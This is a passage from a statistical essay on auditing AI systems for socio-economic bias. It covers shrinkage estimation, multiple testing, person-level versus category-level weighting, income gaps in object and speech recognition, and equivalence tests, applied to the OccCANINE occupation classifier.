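With the same figures as before and an average recall of 0.95, a measured recall of 0.75 becomes 0.92 if it comes from four records and 0.78 if it comes from 100, but stays at 0.75 if it comes from 10,000. This biases each estimate slightly towards the average, but it reduces the noise in the small codes so much that their estimates are usually closer to the truth.

Herlihy and colleagues tested several estimation methods on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They divided 5,000 hospital admissions into 32 groups by race, age and gender, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 admissions. They checked their estimates against a larger set of 73,988 admissions. Two classic shrinkage methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, were much more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially in groups of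 25 or fewer.

Their own method, structured regression, did about as well. It predicts each group's performance from features such as age, race and medical history, and it includes a separate adjustment for every group. The method chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

Σ (predicted score − measured score)² / (standard error)² + λ × Σ|θ|

The first sum rewards a close fit, particularly to precisely measured groups. The second penalises large coefficients, so a group gets its own adjustment only if the data support it strongly enough. When λ is zero, the method returns the original scores, and when λ is very large, it gives every group the same score. The researchers chose the λ that best predicted held-out data. The resulting confidence intervals were up to 20 per cent narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

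How much shrinkage helps depends heavily on the value the estimates are shrunk towards. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded answers each. The typical error of the separate estimates was 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking them towards a common average barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when the researchers also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and grouped related tasks. For occupation codes, similar information could come from the number of training examples, the variety of job descriptions and the classifier's performance on neighbouring codes.

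Shrunken estimates should not go back into an ordinary status regression. If every code had four test records, shrinking towards a common average with the weights above would flatten the slope to about 17 per cent of its original size. If codes at the top of the social scale were rarer, the shrinkage would be strongest where a disparity might be. Shrinking towards a line that already includes status has the opposite problem, because the estimates then partly repeat the pattern the regression is supposed to test. The multilevel model avoids both problems by estimating the slope and the individual codes together.

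### Testing a thousand codes

An auditor may want to test each code separately to find the ones with unusually low recall. With 1,055 tests at the 5 per cent level, about 50 codes could appear significant even if the classifier handled all of them equally well. There are three common corrections:

- Bonferroni divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05 / 1,055, or about 0.00005.
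- Holm–Bonferroni applies that limit to the smallest p-value, then divides by 1,054 for the next smallest, and so on until one fails. It gives the same protection against any false alarm and misses fewer real differences.
- Benjamini–Hochberg allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the significant results to, for example, 5 per cent. It suits an auditor who wants a list of codes to check by hand.

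The meval toolbox corrects for multiple tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method. It compares each group with a contrasting group, for example women under 25 with men aged 25 or over, which requires far fewer tests than comparing every pair of groups. To calculate a p-value, it repeatedly shuffles the group labels and counts how often the difference, divided by its standard error, is at least as large as in the real data. It uses both the p-value and the size of the difference to select which groups to display, so that tiny groups with extreme scores don't fill the list.

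In the chest X-ray study, Bissoto and colleagues compared each group with all other images and applied a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the algorithm's 15 groups and in 8 of 17 ordinary patient and image groups. Recall (sensitivity) differed in 7 of 15 and 6 of 17. Recall can be imprecise even for a large group, because it counts only patients who have the condition. Among 1,696 images of patients with a collapsed lung, recall for an enlarged heart was 0.39, with a margin of error of 0.25.

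Bonferroni correction makes small categories almost impossible to flag. If the expected recall is 0.95, a code with three test records cannot reach the corrected significance limit even when the classifier gets all three wrong. Without any correction, a code needs at least 59 test records before a perfect score is significantly better than 0.95. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a method for calculating such limits for groups of any size. If a code has too few records to reach the limit, its absence from a list of problems is not evidence that the classifier handles it well.

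The status slope is a single test, so it needs no correction for the number of codes. It would need a correction for multiple testing if the auditor tried several status scales, performance measures or subsets of the data and reported only the most striking result.

### The typical category and the typical person

Equal weighting and weighting by test count can give different answers even when every recall is known exactly. The six codes below are invented, and each code's test count is proportional to the number of people with that code in the archive.

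| Occupation | Status score | Test count | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labourers | 40 | 9,000 | 0.94 |
| Basket makers | 40 | 100 | 0.96 |
| Chimney sweeps | 40 | 100 | 0.95 |
| Merchants | 70 | 4,800 | 0.98 |
| Architects | 70 | 100 | 0.86 |
| Astronomers | 70 | 100 | 0.80 |

Average recall across occupation codes falls from 0.95 at the lower status to 0.88 at the higher one, so a regression that weights codes equally has a slope of −0.0023. Average recall across people rises from 0.940 to 0.974, because most high-status people are merchants. Weighting codes by test count therefore gives a slope of +0.0011.

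With a τ of 0.05, the precision weights described above give a slope of −0.0021, close to the equally weighted result. If τ were nearly zero, the weights would approach the test counts and the slope would turn positive. An auditor who chose precision weights only to reduce noise could therefore switch from one question to the other without noticing.

Medical researchers face the same choice in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three clusters of 10 people, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The effect averages 3 across clusters but 1.4 across people. When the effect depends on cluster size, multilevel models with a random effect for each cluster can give biased estimates of both averages, and a larger trial does not remove the bias.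 Kahan and colleagues recommend deciding which average the study needs, then weighting the data to match.

A historian comparing the recorded careers of rich and poor people needs the slope weighted by person, preferably using the mix of occupations in the archive under study. This slope has its own small-sample problem, because a few large occupations can determine it. In the example, labourers and merchants make up 97 per cent of the records, so the slope is little more than a comparison of those two occupations. Standard errors clustered by occupation code allow for this in principle, but they are unreliable when so few codes contain most of the records.

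## Audits that score the person instead of the category

A HISCAM score belongs to an occupation code, so a prosperous carpenter and a destitute one have the same score. Regressing performance on HISCAM can therefore compare only occupations, not rich and poor people within an occupation. Audits of image, speech and language systems usually assign the socio-economic score to the household in a photograph or the speaker on a recording, so they can test whether a system makes more errors for poorer people even when the correct label is the same.

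### A gap inside every occupation

Suppose clerks recorded richer carpenters as "master carpenter" and poorer ones as "jobs with wood", and described people in other occupations just as unevenly. The table gives invented recall figures for three occupations, each with equal numbers of richer and poorer people.

| Occupation | Status score | Recall, richer half | Recall, poorer half | Recall, everyone |
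|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 50 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Grocers | 60 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Schoolteachers | 70 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Every occupation has a recall of 0.94, so the status slope is zero. But the classifier miscodes 10 per cent of the poorer people and only 2 per cent of the richer ones.

A gap in recall between richer and poorer people has two parts. Let pₕ be the share of richer people who work in occupation h and Rₕ the classifier's recall for them, and let qₕ and Qₕ be the same figures for poorer people. Then

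gap = Σ (pₕ − qₕ) × (Rₕ + Qₕ)/2 + Σ (pₕ + qₕ)/2 × (Rₕ − Qₕ)

The first sum is the part that comes from richer and poorer people working in different occupations, some of which are easier to code. The second is the part that arises within occupations. In the example, the first sum is zero and the second is 0.08.

A status slope can also make a gap between richer and poorer people within each occupation look like a difference between occupations. Suppose the classifier finds 98 per cent of richer people and 90 per cent of poorer people in every occupation, but poorer people make up 80 per cent of carpenters, half of grocers and 20 per cent of schoolteachers. Recall is then 0.916, 0.940 and 0.964, which gives a slope of +0.0024. An auditor would conclude that low-status occupations are harder to code, although recall for people of the same means is the same in every occupation.

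With a score for each person, an auditor can estimate the gap within occupations directly:

yᵢ = αₕ + β × incomeᵢ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if person i receives the correct label and 0 otherwise, and αₕ is a separate intercept for each category. The slope β reflects only differences between people in the same category. Anything the whole category shares, including its training count and HISCAM score, drops out, so category frequency can neither confound nor mediate the slope. Rarity can still affect the slope if, within a category, poorer people's job descriptions are less common.

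### Photographs from rich and poor homes

Many of these audits use Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in people's homes. It contains 38,479 images from 63 countries, and each image comes with the household's monthly income, from $26.90 to $19,671. The income figure reflects what the household reports consuming, adjusted for household size and local prices. Since every photograph has an object label, researchers can compare how well a system recognises the same kind of object in rich and poor homes.

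DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, used an earlier version of the dataset, with 264 homes in 54 countries. They kept 117 kinds of object and left out abstract labels such as "most loved item". They tested five commercial recognition services, including Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's, and one model trained on public data. Human judges decided whether any of a system's top five guesses matched the label. Accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500, and all six systems showed the same pattern. In a Nepalese home with $288 a month, all six mistook soap for food.

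That comparison does not control for the mix of objects, so part of the gap could arise because poorer homes contributed more photographs of difficult objects. Photographs from the same home also share a camera and similar lighting, so the images from the 264 homes provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images would.

Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, compared income groups within each category. They tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. For each label, they ranked every photograph by its match with a phrase such as "This is a photo of a toilet". If 200 photographs had that label, they kept the top 200. An income group's recall is the share of its photographs with that label that they kept.

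Of the 199 labels with photographs from all four income quarters, 137 followed the overall pattern of lower recall for poorer homes. Recall for toilet paper was 7.3 per cent in the poorest quarter, 36.7 and 69.9 per cent in the middle two, and 86.5 per cent in the richest. The number of training images labelled "toilet paper" cannot explain these differences, because it is the same for every home.

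The size of the gap depends partly on the cut-off. CLIP's average match score across all labels was not much lower in the poorest quarter (0.233) than in the richest (0.256). But all income groups share one cut-off for each label, so a modest fall in scores can push most of a group's photographs below it. A single cut-off had a similar effect in the chest X-ray case described earlier.

### Why recognition fails at low incomes

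In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), Gustafson, Richards and colleagues looked for the visual differences behind the errors. CLIP's accuracy was 25.7 per cent lower on photographs from low-income homes than on those from high-income homes, counting a photograph as correct if the label was among the model's top five predictions. Annotators compared about 14,000 photographs with three typical images of the same object and chose which of 16 factors made each photograph different. They selected texture for 10.2 per cent of images from low-income homes and 2.0 per cent of those from high-income homes.

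The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = (share of errors with the factor − share of all images with the factor) / share of all images with the factor

A ratio of zero means that the factor is as common among errors as among all images. The ratio for texture was 0.88, so unusual texture was 88 per cent more common among CLIP's errors than overall. Texture also had the highest ratio in low-income homes, where darker lighting and partly hidden objects were the other main factors.

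An error ratio does not show that texture causes the errors, because an object with an unusual texture may differ in other ways too. A woven mat used as a bed, for example, differs from a mattress in shape as well as texture. Gustafson and colleagues therefore compared a standard image classifier with one trained to rely less on texture. On low-income images marked for texture, accuracy rose from 25.2 to 29.3 per cent. This is evidence that texture matters, but annotators marked it on only a tenth of low-income images, so the gain adds only about 0.4 percentage points to overall accuracy for low-income homes.

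They also checked two rival explanations. The correlation between accuracy and image resolution was below 0.05, and the correlation with the number of training images in a category was below 0.25 for all five models tested. They concluded that neither explains much of the variation in errors. A category's size is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, but rarity could still matter, because the photographs from poor homes may look like very few of the training images in their category.

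Income and region are also hard to separate in these data. Gustafson and colleagues report that 56 per cent of low-income images come from Africa and none from Europe, while only 6 per cent of high-income images come from Africa. Some of the income gap could therefore reflect regional differences in objects or buildings. DeVries and colleagues report additional results suggesting that income matters apart from region, but neither study estimates how much of the gap remains between rich and poor homes in the same country.

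### Rare objects in common categories

High-status occupations tend to be rare in OccCANINE's data, whereas in image collections the belongings of poorer households are rare. DeVries and colleagues mapped where the photographs in three popular training collections came from and found far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to their populations. They suggest this is partly because the collectors searched the web with English words. A search for "wedding" in English returns different pictures from a search for the same word in Hindi.

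In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) relabelled Dollar Street and listed the 100 objects that appeared least often, such as calabashes and earthen pots. Only eight of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet collection match objects on this list. Thirty-four of the objects have no category in any of seven major collections.

A category with plenty of training examples can still include rare kinds. A model may have been trained on many thousands of toothbrush images, hardly any of which show chewing sticks. An auditor who controls for the number of toothbrush images would miss this problem. The same problem could affect an occupation coder trained on thousands of carpenters, almost none of them described as "jobs with wood".

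Changing the training data is a more direct test of whether rarity causes the gap. *No Filter* (2024) compares models trained on English-only data with models trained on data from around the world. With English-only data, accuracy on Dollar Street was 29.9 per cent for homes with incomes below $200 a month and 62.4 per cent for those above $1,998, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. One version of the global data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. The global data also lowered performance on standard benchmarks, whose images come mostly from Western countries.

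### Labels that suit richer homes

Some of the gap may come from the reference labels. DeVries and colleagues note that a Dollar Street photograph labelled "refrigerator" may show a pot that a poor family uses to keep food cool. A model that answers "pot" has described the object correctly, but the audit counts this as an error.

Annotators in the study by Gustafson and colleagues disagreed with the label on 2,476 images, or 18.1 per cent. The researchers then showed these images to more people. Those from the region of the photograph rejected the label 49.1 per cent of the time, and those from elsewhere rejected it 46.8 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that regional differences in word meaning were not an important source of variation. But similar rates of disagreement across regions do not show that the labels are correct, or whether disputed labels are more common in poor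 homes.

Toilet paper was the most disputed label, with 88.4 per cent disagreement, followed by refrigerators with 83.5 per cent. Some of the photographs labelled "toilet paper" in the 2023 study by Nwatu and colleagues show grass, leaves, newspaper or water. The recall of 7.3 per cent in the poorest quarter is weak evidence that CLIP fails to recognise toilet paper in poor homes, since many of the photographs from those homes may not show any.

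In their 2025 study, Nwatu and colleagues replaced the name of each object with its function, so that "bed" became an object that provides a place to sleep. The gap in recall between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP2, a newer model of the same kind. However, recall also fell overall, and a description that worked badly for everyone would also narrow the gap. For example, when given the function of a dishwasher, CLIP retrieved pictures of dishes and cutlery.

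Descriptions that combine an object's name with its function, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", give better evidence. They raised CLIP's recall markedly for poorer homes and lowered it only slightly for richer ones, so a mismatch between names and objects probably accounts for some of the original gap.

An earlier experiment reversed the gap without retraining the model. In *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024) added country names to the text that a multilingual model matched with photographs, for example "This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon". The figures for the description without a country name are calculated from the changes they report.

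| Description | Recall, poorest quarter | Recall, richest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Object name only | 21.5% | 44.4% |
| Object name with a poor country's name | 31.2% | 21.9% |

The model had evidently learned something about objects in poor homes that the plain description did not bring out. The original gap remains for someone who searches for "cutlery" without naming a country, so it still matters. An audit has to report the wording it used, because the wording can change which group does worse. Translating the description into a local language was no substitute, since it lowered recall on lower-income images in 35 of 39 countries.

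### More data and newer models

The studies from 2019 to 2025 do not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because their methods differ. DeVries and colleagues had people judge whether a guess fitted the object, while later researchers mostly scored models against fixed category names. The choice of photographs and the income brackets also changed. These differences could account for the entire rise from about 10 per cent in 2019 to 25.7 per cent in 2023.

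Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared models on the same photographs. They trained models of three sizes on 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion unique image-text pairs from the web. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so training on the smaller collections repeated the same pairs. The table gives the gap in Dollar Street accuracy, in percentage points, between homes with monthly incomes above $1,998 and those below $200.

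| Model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Middle | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Largest | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger collection reduces disparities. Their figures support this for the smallest model, but the gap between the poorest and richest homes hardly changed for the other two. The largest model's accuracy rose slightly for both groups, from 32.3 to 34.1 per cent in the poorest homes and from 64.5 to 66.1 per cent in the richest.

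When the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, the middle-sized model's accuracy at identifying the country of a Dollar Street photograph rose from 35.9 to 41.7 per cent, but its income gap did not shrink.

One possible reason is that the larger collection had the same mix of rich and poor homes as the smaller ones. As with the word "agent" earlier, adding examples in the same proportions does not change which label is the best guess. Another possible reason is that almost nobody on the web calls a clay pot a refrigerator, so more training would not teach a model to do so. The first problem calls for a different mix of training data and the second for different labels. Repeating the test on photographs whose labels nobody disputes could help distinguish between them.

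These were research models with at most about 600 million parameters, far smaller than the assistants in common use in late 2026, so those assistants may not show the same gaps. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026) tested more recent language models on a different task, answering geographical questions about places around the world, and found smaller differences. It adjusted the results so that every income tier had the same mix of question types. All the models answered more accurately about high-income regions, by margins from 1.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B to 5.8 for Gemini-3-Flash.

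The margins grew to between 4.4 and 9.0 points when the researchers supplied the facts needed for each answer. But the supplied material contained about twice as many relevant facts for high-income regions, which may be why the models did better there. Every model was still least accurate for low-income regions, but the highest accuracy was in a middle tier, a pattern that a straight line fitted across the tiers would miss.

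*MultiGlobeQA* scores places, not the people who ask about them. A poor person in Paris and a rich one in Lagos would get the same answers to the same questions, so the result is weak evidence on whether the models serve poorer users worse.

### Speech and language by social class

Class affects how people speak as well as what they own. The linguist William Labov showed in 1964 that staff in New York's more prestigious department stores were more likely to pronounce the r in "fourth floor". A system trained mainly on middle-class speech could therefore make more errors for working-class speakers who say the same words.

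In *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) tested whether errors follow socio-economic status, using 95,000 utterances from 19 films and television series. They used fiction because recordings of real people labelled by class raise privacy problems. The team assigned each production's class and race from its setting and main characters, and at least one researcher knew each production. A whole series usually received one class label, so the score doesn't describe a real person or, in most cases, an individual character.

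For speech recognition, they compared automatic transcripts with subtitles and calculated the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the subtitles

In the American productions, three speech recognisers made fewer errors for higher-class characters and for white characters. The pattern was strongest for Wav2Vec2, the oldest of the three. The researchers could not reliably match lines to speakers, so they calculated one error rate for each episode or film.

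This makes it hard to separate class from everything else that differs between productions. The only series about better-off Black characters is *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*, a studio comedy. The lower-class productions with mostly Black casts include *When They See Us*, a drama about a criminal case. Background noise, overlapping speech or looser subtitles could produce the same difference in error rates. The team counted *Trailer Park Boys*, one of the lower-class white series, as American, but it is set in Canada, so accent also varies with class.

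The team also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. For a text of N words (or word pieces),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words))

A model with a perplexity of 200 is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely words. Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that lower status leads to higher perplexity, but their averages do not rise or fall steadily with class. Among white characters in American productions, perplexity was highest for the upper class, at 302, compared with 275 for the lower class and 229 for the middle class.

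The significance tests for perplexity treat every sentence as independent, although sentences from the same series share writers and subjects. This can make the evidence look stronger than it is, as with the audio clips that Herlihy and colleagues reanalysed.

Category frequency affects another of the results. The researchers report that grammar checkers correct lower-class characters more often, citing a plot they describe as a count of corrected utterances in each class. Lower-class and lower-to-middle-class productions supply more than half of all utterances in their data table, so they would have the most corrections even if the checkers corrected every class at the same rate. Dividing each count by the number of utterances in that class would remove this effect.

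A better-controlled speech test would have people of different classes read the same passage in the same recording conditions. *MultiGlobeQA* similarly translates one set of questions into 17 languages. When the models answered from their own knowledge, the best and worst languages differed by at most 2.1 percentage points. But a shared passage would measure only the part of the disparity due to pronunciation. Class differences in vocabulary may also cause errors in everyday use, so measuring the whole disparity requires spontaneous speech.

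### Measuring a person's status

A person's class is harder to score than an occupation's. In *Impoverished Language Technology*, Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy (2024) found only about 20 papers that dealt with socio-economic status in a large archive of language-technology research. Most used one or two measures, usually income or education. Researchers can also ask people to place themselves on a ladder representing society, which takes one question and is less intrusive than asking about pay.

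These measures can give different results for the same person. A retired teacher may be highly educated but have a low income, and a homemaker in a rich household may have no personal income. Cercas Curry and colleagues therefore recommend recording several objective measures when researchers recruit participants directly, and at least the ladder question when they cannot.

Some papers in the survey assign people the average income or education of their county or country. This has a limitation similar to HISCAM's, because everyone in the same area gets the same score. An audit with area scores can show that a system does worse in poor areas, but not whether poor residents fare worse than their richer neighbours.

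A personal score can include occupational scores. The Great British Class Survey, which divided Britons into seven classes, asked respondents about the occupations of people they knew and scored those occupations with CAMSIS, the method behind HISCAM.

### What remains after controls

The table compares the main results. "Held fixed" means that the comparison itself removes differences in that variable.

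| Audit | Score describes | Held fixed | Result for the poorer group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeVries and colleagues, 2019 | Household | Neither objects nor region | Accuracy about 10% lower |
| Nwatu and colleagues, 2023 | Household | Object category | Lower recall in 137 of 199 categories |
| Gustafson and colleagues, 2023 | Household | Neither objects nor region | Accuracy 25.7% lower |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024 | Film or series | Race and country, in part | More speech errors, mixed results for perplexity |
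| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Household | Neither objects nor region | Accuracy 29 to 33 points lower |
| *MultiGlobeQA*, 2026 | Region | Mix of question types | Accuracy 1.0 to 5.8 points lower |

The image results are the most convincing, because the gap appears within most object categories and in models with very different designs. Some of the gap probably arises because particular objects are rare within their category, as the training experiment in *No Filter* suggests. None of the image audits measures how many training images resemble each test photograph, so they cannot show how much of the gap would remain if the objects were equally rare. The speech result is weaker, because only a few productions represent each class.

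Adding training data for rare categories could narrow a gap in error rates between categories without changing a gap within them. For example, more records of judges, a rare occupation, would help a classifier recognize judges but not poor carpenters whose descriptions differ from those of rich carpenters.

### A test within historical occupations

An auditor could use marriage registers that list fathers' occupations to look for a gap within occupations. The auditor could take all grooms whose reference code is carpenter and test whether the classifier assigns that code more often to those with high-status fathers than to those with low-status fathers. The regression with a separate intercept for each category does this for every occupation at once, with the father's HISCAM score in place of income.

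Some parish clerks may have written fuller descriptions than others, so each register should have its own intercept too. A father's status is only a rough guide to his son's, so using it would probably make the gap look smaller than it is. Tax or probate records would give a better measure of wealth where researchers can link them to the grooms. OccCANINE's sources include English marriage certificates, so its developers could start with the fathers' occupations wherever the files still link fathers to sons.

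## What a null result shows about fairness

In both the February 2024 version and the latest version of their paper, Dahl and colleagues write beneath the plot of performance against status that the lack of a visible pattern "suggests a non-biased performance of the model". Going from a flat line to a fair tool takes several steps:

1. The status slope is not statistically significant.
2. So performance has no relationship with status.
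3. So the classifier is unbiased.
4. So its use is fair.

The later audit meets the first condition only when the regression includes the training count, and even then the other three claims need further evidence.

### How often the audit would miss a real gap

A test can fail to find a relationship because there is none or because the data are too imprecise to show it. Statistical power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. The table shows the power of the later audit at the 5 per cent level, using the standard error of 0.0003. The gaps are differences in performance across 50 HISCAM points, about the distance from farmers to judges. The middle column shows what each gap would mean if the average error rate were 4 per cent.

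| True gap over 50 points | Error rates at lower and higher status | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 3.5% and 4.5% | 10% |
| 2 points | 3% and 5% | 27% |
| 3 points | 2.5% and 5.5% | 52% |
| 4 points | 2% and 6% | 76% |
| 5 points | 1.5% and 6.5% | 92% |

If OccCANINE made errors on 3 per cent of records at the lower status and 5 per cent at the higher, an audit of this precision would miss the difference almost three times in four.

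Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80 per cent. The smallest slope that the audit can detect with this power is

(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0008

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Over 50 points, this slope produces a difference of 4.2 percentage points, slightly more than the tool's overall error rate.

The same limit applies to comparisons between groups of people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes it as the smallest disparity that a test can detect in a group of a given size. In an example from *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, a classifier rejects 90 per cent of the population. The test then cannot find a significant disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the classifier rejects all of them.

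Researchers often mistake a null result for proof of no effect. For *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, Fitzgerald (2024) collected 279 claims of no effect from the abstracts of five leading economics journals. More than 72 per cent had no qualification, such as a reference to statistical significance or effect size. Fitzgerald then reproduced 876 of the estimates behind these claims. Almost a third had less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small.

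### Testing whether a gap is small

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and the test assumes the true effect is at least that large unless the data provide strong evidence against it. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, point out that showing an effect is negligible is different from showing it is exactly zero. A status audit only has to show that the effect is negligible, since a gap of a hundredth of a percentage point would harm nobody's research.

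For an estimated slope b with standard error SE and a margin Δ, the result must satisfy two conditions:

(b + Δ) / SE > 1.645

(Δ − b) / SE > 1.645

The first one-sided test rules out a slope of −Δ or steeper, and the second rules out a slope of +Δ or steeper. Both succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval for the slope lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is set at 90% because each test allows a 5% risk of error on one side.

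The later audit's slope, with the training count included, is −0.0004, with a 95% interval from about −0.0010 to +0.0002. An occupation 50 HISCAM points higher in status could therefore do between 5 percentage points worse and 1 point better. The 90% interval for the same gap is 4.5 points worse to 0.5 points better, so the result passes an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 4 points or less.

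The next table shows the same calculation for both audits. Figures are in percentage points over 50 HISCAM points and are approximate because the published slopes have only four decimal places.

| Slope | 95% interval | 90% interval | Smallest margin it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later audit, with training count | −4.9 to +0.9 | −4.5 to +0.5 | 4.5 |
| Later audit, without | −5.4 to +0.4 | −5.0 to 0.0 | 5 |
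| 2024 accuracy, with training count | −2.5 to +10.5 | −1.5 to +9.5 | 9.5 |
| 2024 accuracy, without | −12.5 to +2.5 | −11.3 to +1.3 | 11.5 |
| 2024 recall, with training count | −0.5 to +6.0 | 0.0 to +5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2024 recall, without | −3.5 to +3.5 | −2.9 to +2.9 | 3 |

All but one of these slopes are insignificant at the 10 per cent level, but they support very different conclusions. The 2024 recall slope without the training count is fairly good evidence that any gap in recall was small. The 2024 accuracy slopes are compatible with gaps of more than 10 points, in opposite directions. A standard error of 0.0008 per point is small only because one HISCAM point is a tiny step, though Dahl and colleagues cited their small standard errors in 2024 as a reason to trust the null result.

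Even if OccCANINE's true slope were exactly zero, an audit with a standard error of 0.0003 would need a margin of at least 4.4 points to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. To have the same chance with a margin of 1 point, it would need a standard error less than a quarter as large. With the present scatter, that would take about 20,000 occupation codes, ten times as many as HISCO has.

The developers could instead reduce the scatter by testing more records from rare occupations. If they removed all the sampling noise, and true recall varied by five percentage points between codes of equal status, the standard error would fall to about 0.0001 and the audit could establish a margin of about 1.5 points.

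### Who should set the margin

The margin can decide whether a tool passes, so the tool's developers should not choose it alone. Fitzgerald recommends asking independent experts or the people affected for the smallest effect they would consider meaningful. For OccCANINE, these would be the historians who use its codes. A survey could ask them how large a difference in error rates between farmers and judges would make them check or correct the codes before using them. Different studies may need different margins.

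When the margin is chosen also matters. In an example from Patra and Jha, a school district considering a reading app decides before the trial that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licence fees and teachers' time. OccCANINE's results are already public, so they could influence any margin that historians choose now. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a margin that is too small leaves the test with little power, one that is too large makes the claim meaningless, and the effect of choosing it after the results are known is unclear. A survey of historians would therefore be most useful for the next audit. For existing audits, readers can apply their own margins to the full interval.

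Borrowing a margin from another field can give absurd results. US regulators use a four-fifths rule to compare hiring rates between groups. Applied to recall, the rule would allow 95 per cent for one group and 76 per cent for another, although the classifier would miss positive cases almost five times as often in the second group.

Standardised margins can also make a disparity look smaller when recall figures are noisy, because a correlation compares the slope with the scatter around it. One of the lenient margins that Fitzgerald applied to economics papers was a correlation between −0.1 and +0.1. Depending on the margin and method, 36 to 63 per cent of the estimates failed. OccCANINE's later slope, with the training count included, corresponds to a correlation of about −0.04 and would pass. The 2024 accuracy slope without the training count would also pass, even though it is compatible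 with a gap of 12.5 points. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) develops proper tests for standardised slopes, but standardising is unnecessary in an audit measured in percentage points.

### Methods that presume fairness

Some audit methods certify a model as fair when they get a null result. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does so if the confidence intervals for the model's group disparities contain zero. A model can then pass more easily with less data, because the intervals are wider. Suppose overall recall is 0.95 and the classifier finds 8 of 10 members of one group. A standard 95% interval for that group's recall starts at 0.55 and includes 0.95, so the group passes despite a shortfall of 15 percentage points. A second group, with 10,000 members and a recall of 0.94, has an interval that ends just below 0.945, so it fails with a shortfall of one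 point.

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) replace zero disparity with a tolerance that depends on the legal, ethical or practical context. Their test for certifying a violation assumes the disparity is tolerable and looks for strong evidence that it is not, so a failure to prove a violation does not show that a model complies. This test suits a regulator who wants to avoid false accusations. For early warnings, where missing a problem may be worse than a false alarm, they offer more sensitive tests.

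With a tolerance of 1 percentage point over 50 HISCAM points, OccCANINE's later slope is not steep enough to prove a violation (p ≈ 0.25), but it also fails the equivalence test for the same margin. The data therefore don't show whether the tool is within the tolerance, and Fitzgerald's guidelines require researchers to report such a result as inconclusive.

A certificate of fairness should rest on an upper bound for the disparity. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) gives separate procedures for bounding group disparities and for flagging groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

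### What the interval rules out

The later audit provides good evidence against a large linear disparity in its test data. A gap of 10 percentage points over 50 HISCAM points would mean a slope of −0.0020, which is about five standard errors from the estimate with or without the training count. Related occupation codes may make the published standard error too small, but such a slope would be implausible even if the correct standard error were twice as large. The image-recognition models described earlier had accuracy gaps of around 30 percentage points between the richest and poorest homes. OccCANINE's results show no gap of that size between high-status and low-status occupations.

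The test on 1,055 occupations gives historians reasonable grounds to use the tool on similar records if they can tolerate a difference of 5 or 6 points between farmers and judges, but not yet if they need the difference to be below 2 points.

### What a flat slope can hide

Even if the slope passed a strict equivalence test, that would not rule out several kinds of bias, such as a gap between rich and poor people within the same occupation.

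The later audit leaves out 864 of the codes that OccCANINE can assign. If these had the same average recall and the same spread of status as the rest, but a slope of −0.0020, the slope for all the codes together would be about −0.0011, nearly three times the published figure. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the slope for the omitted codes. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) discusses the same problem for audits by race or sex, where the people with missing labels may belong disproportionately to one group.

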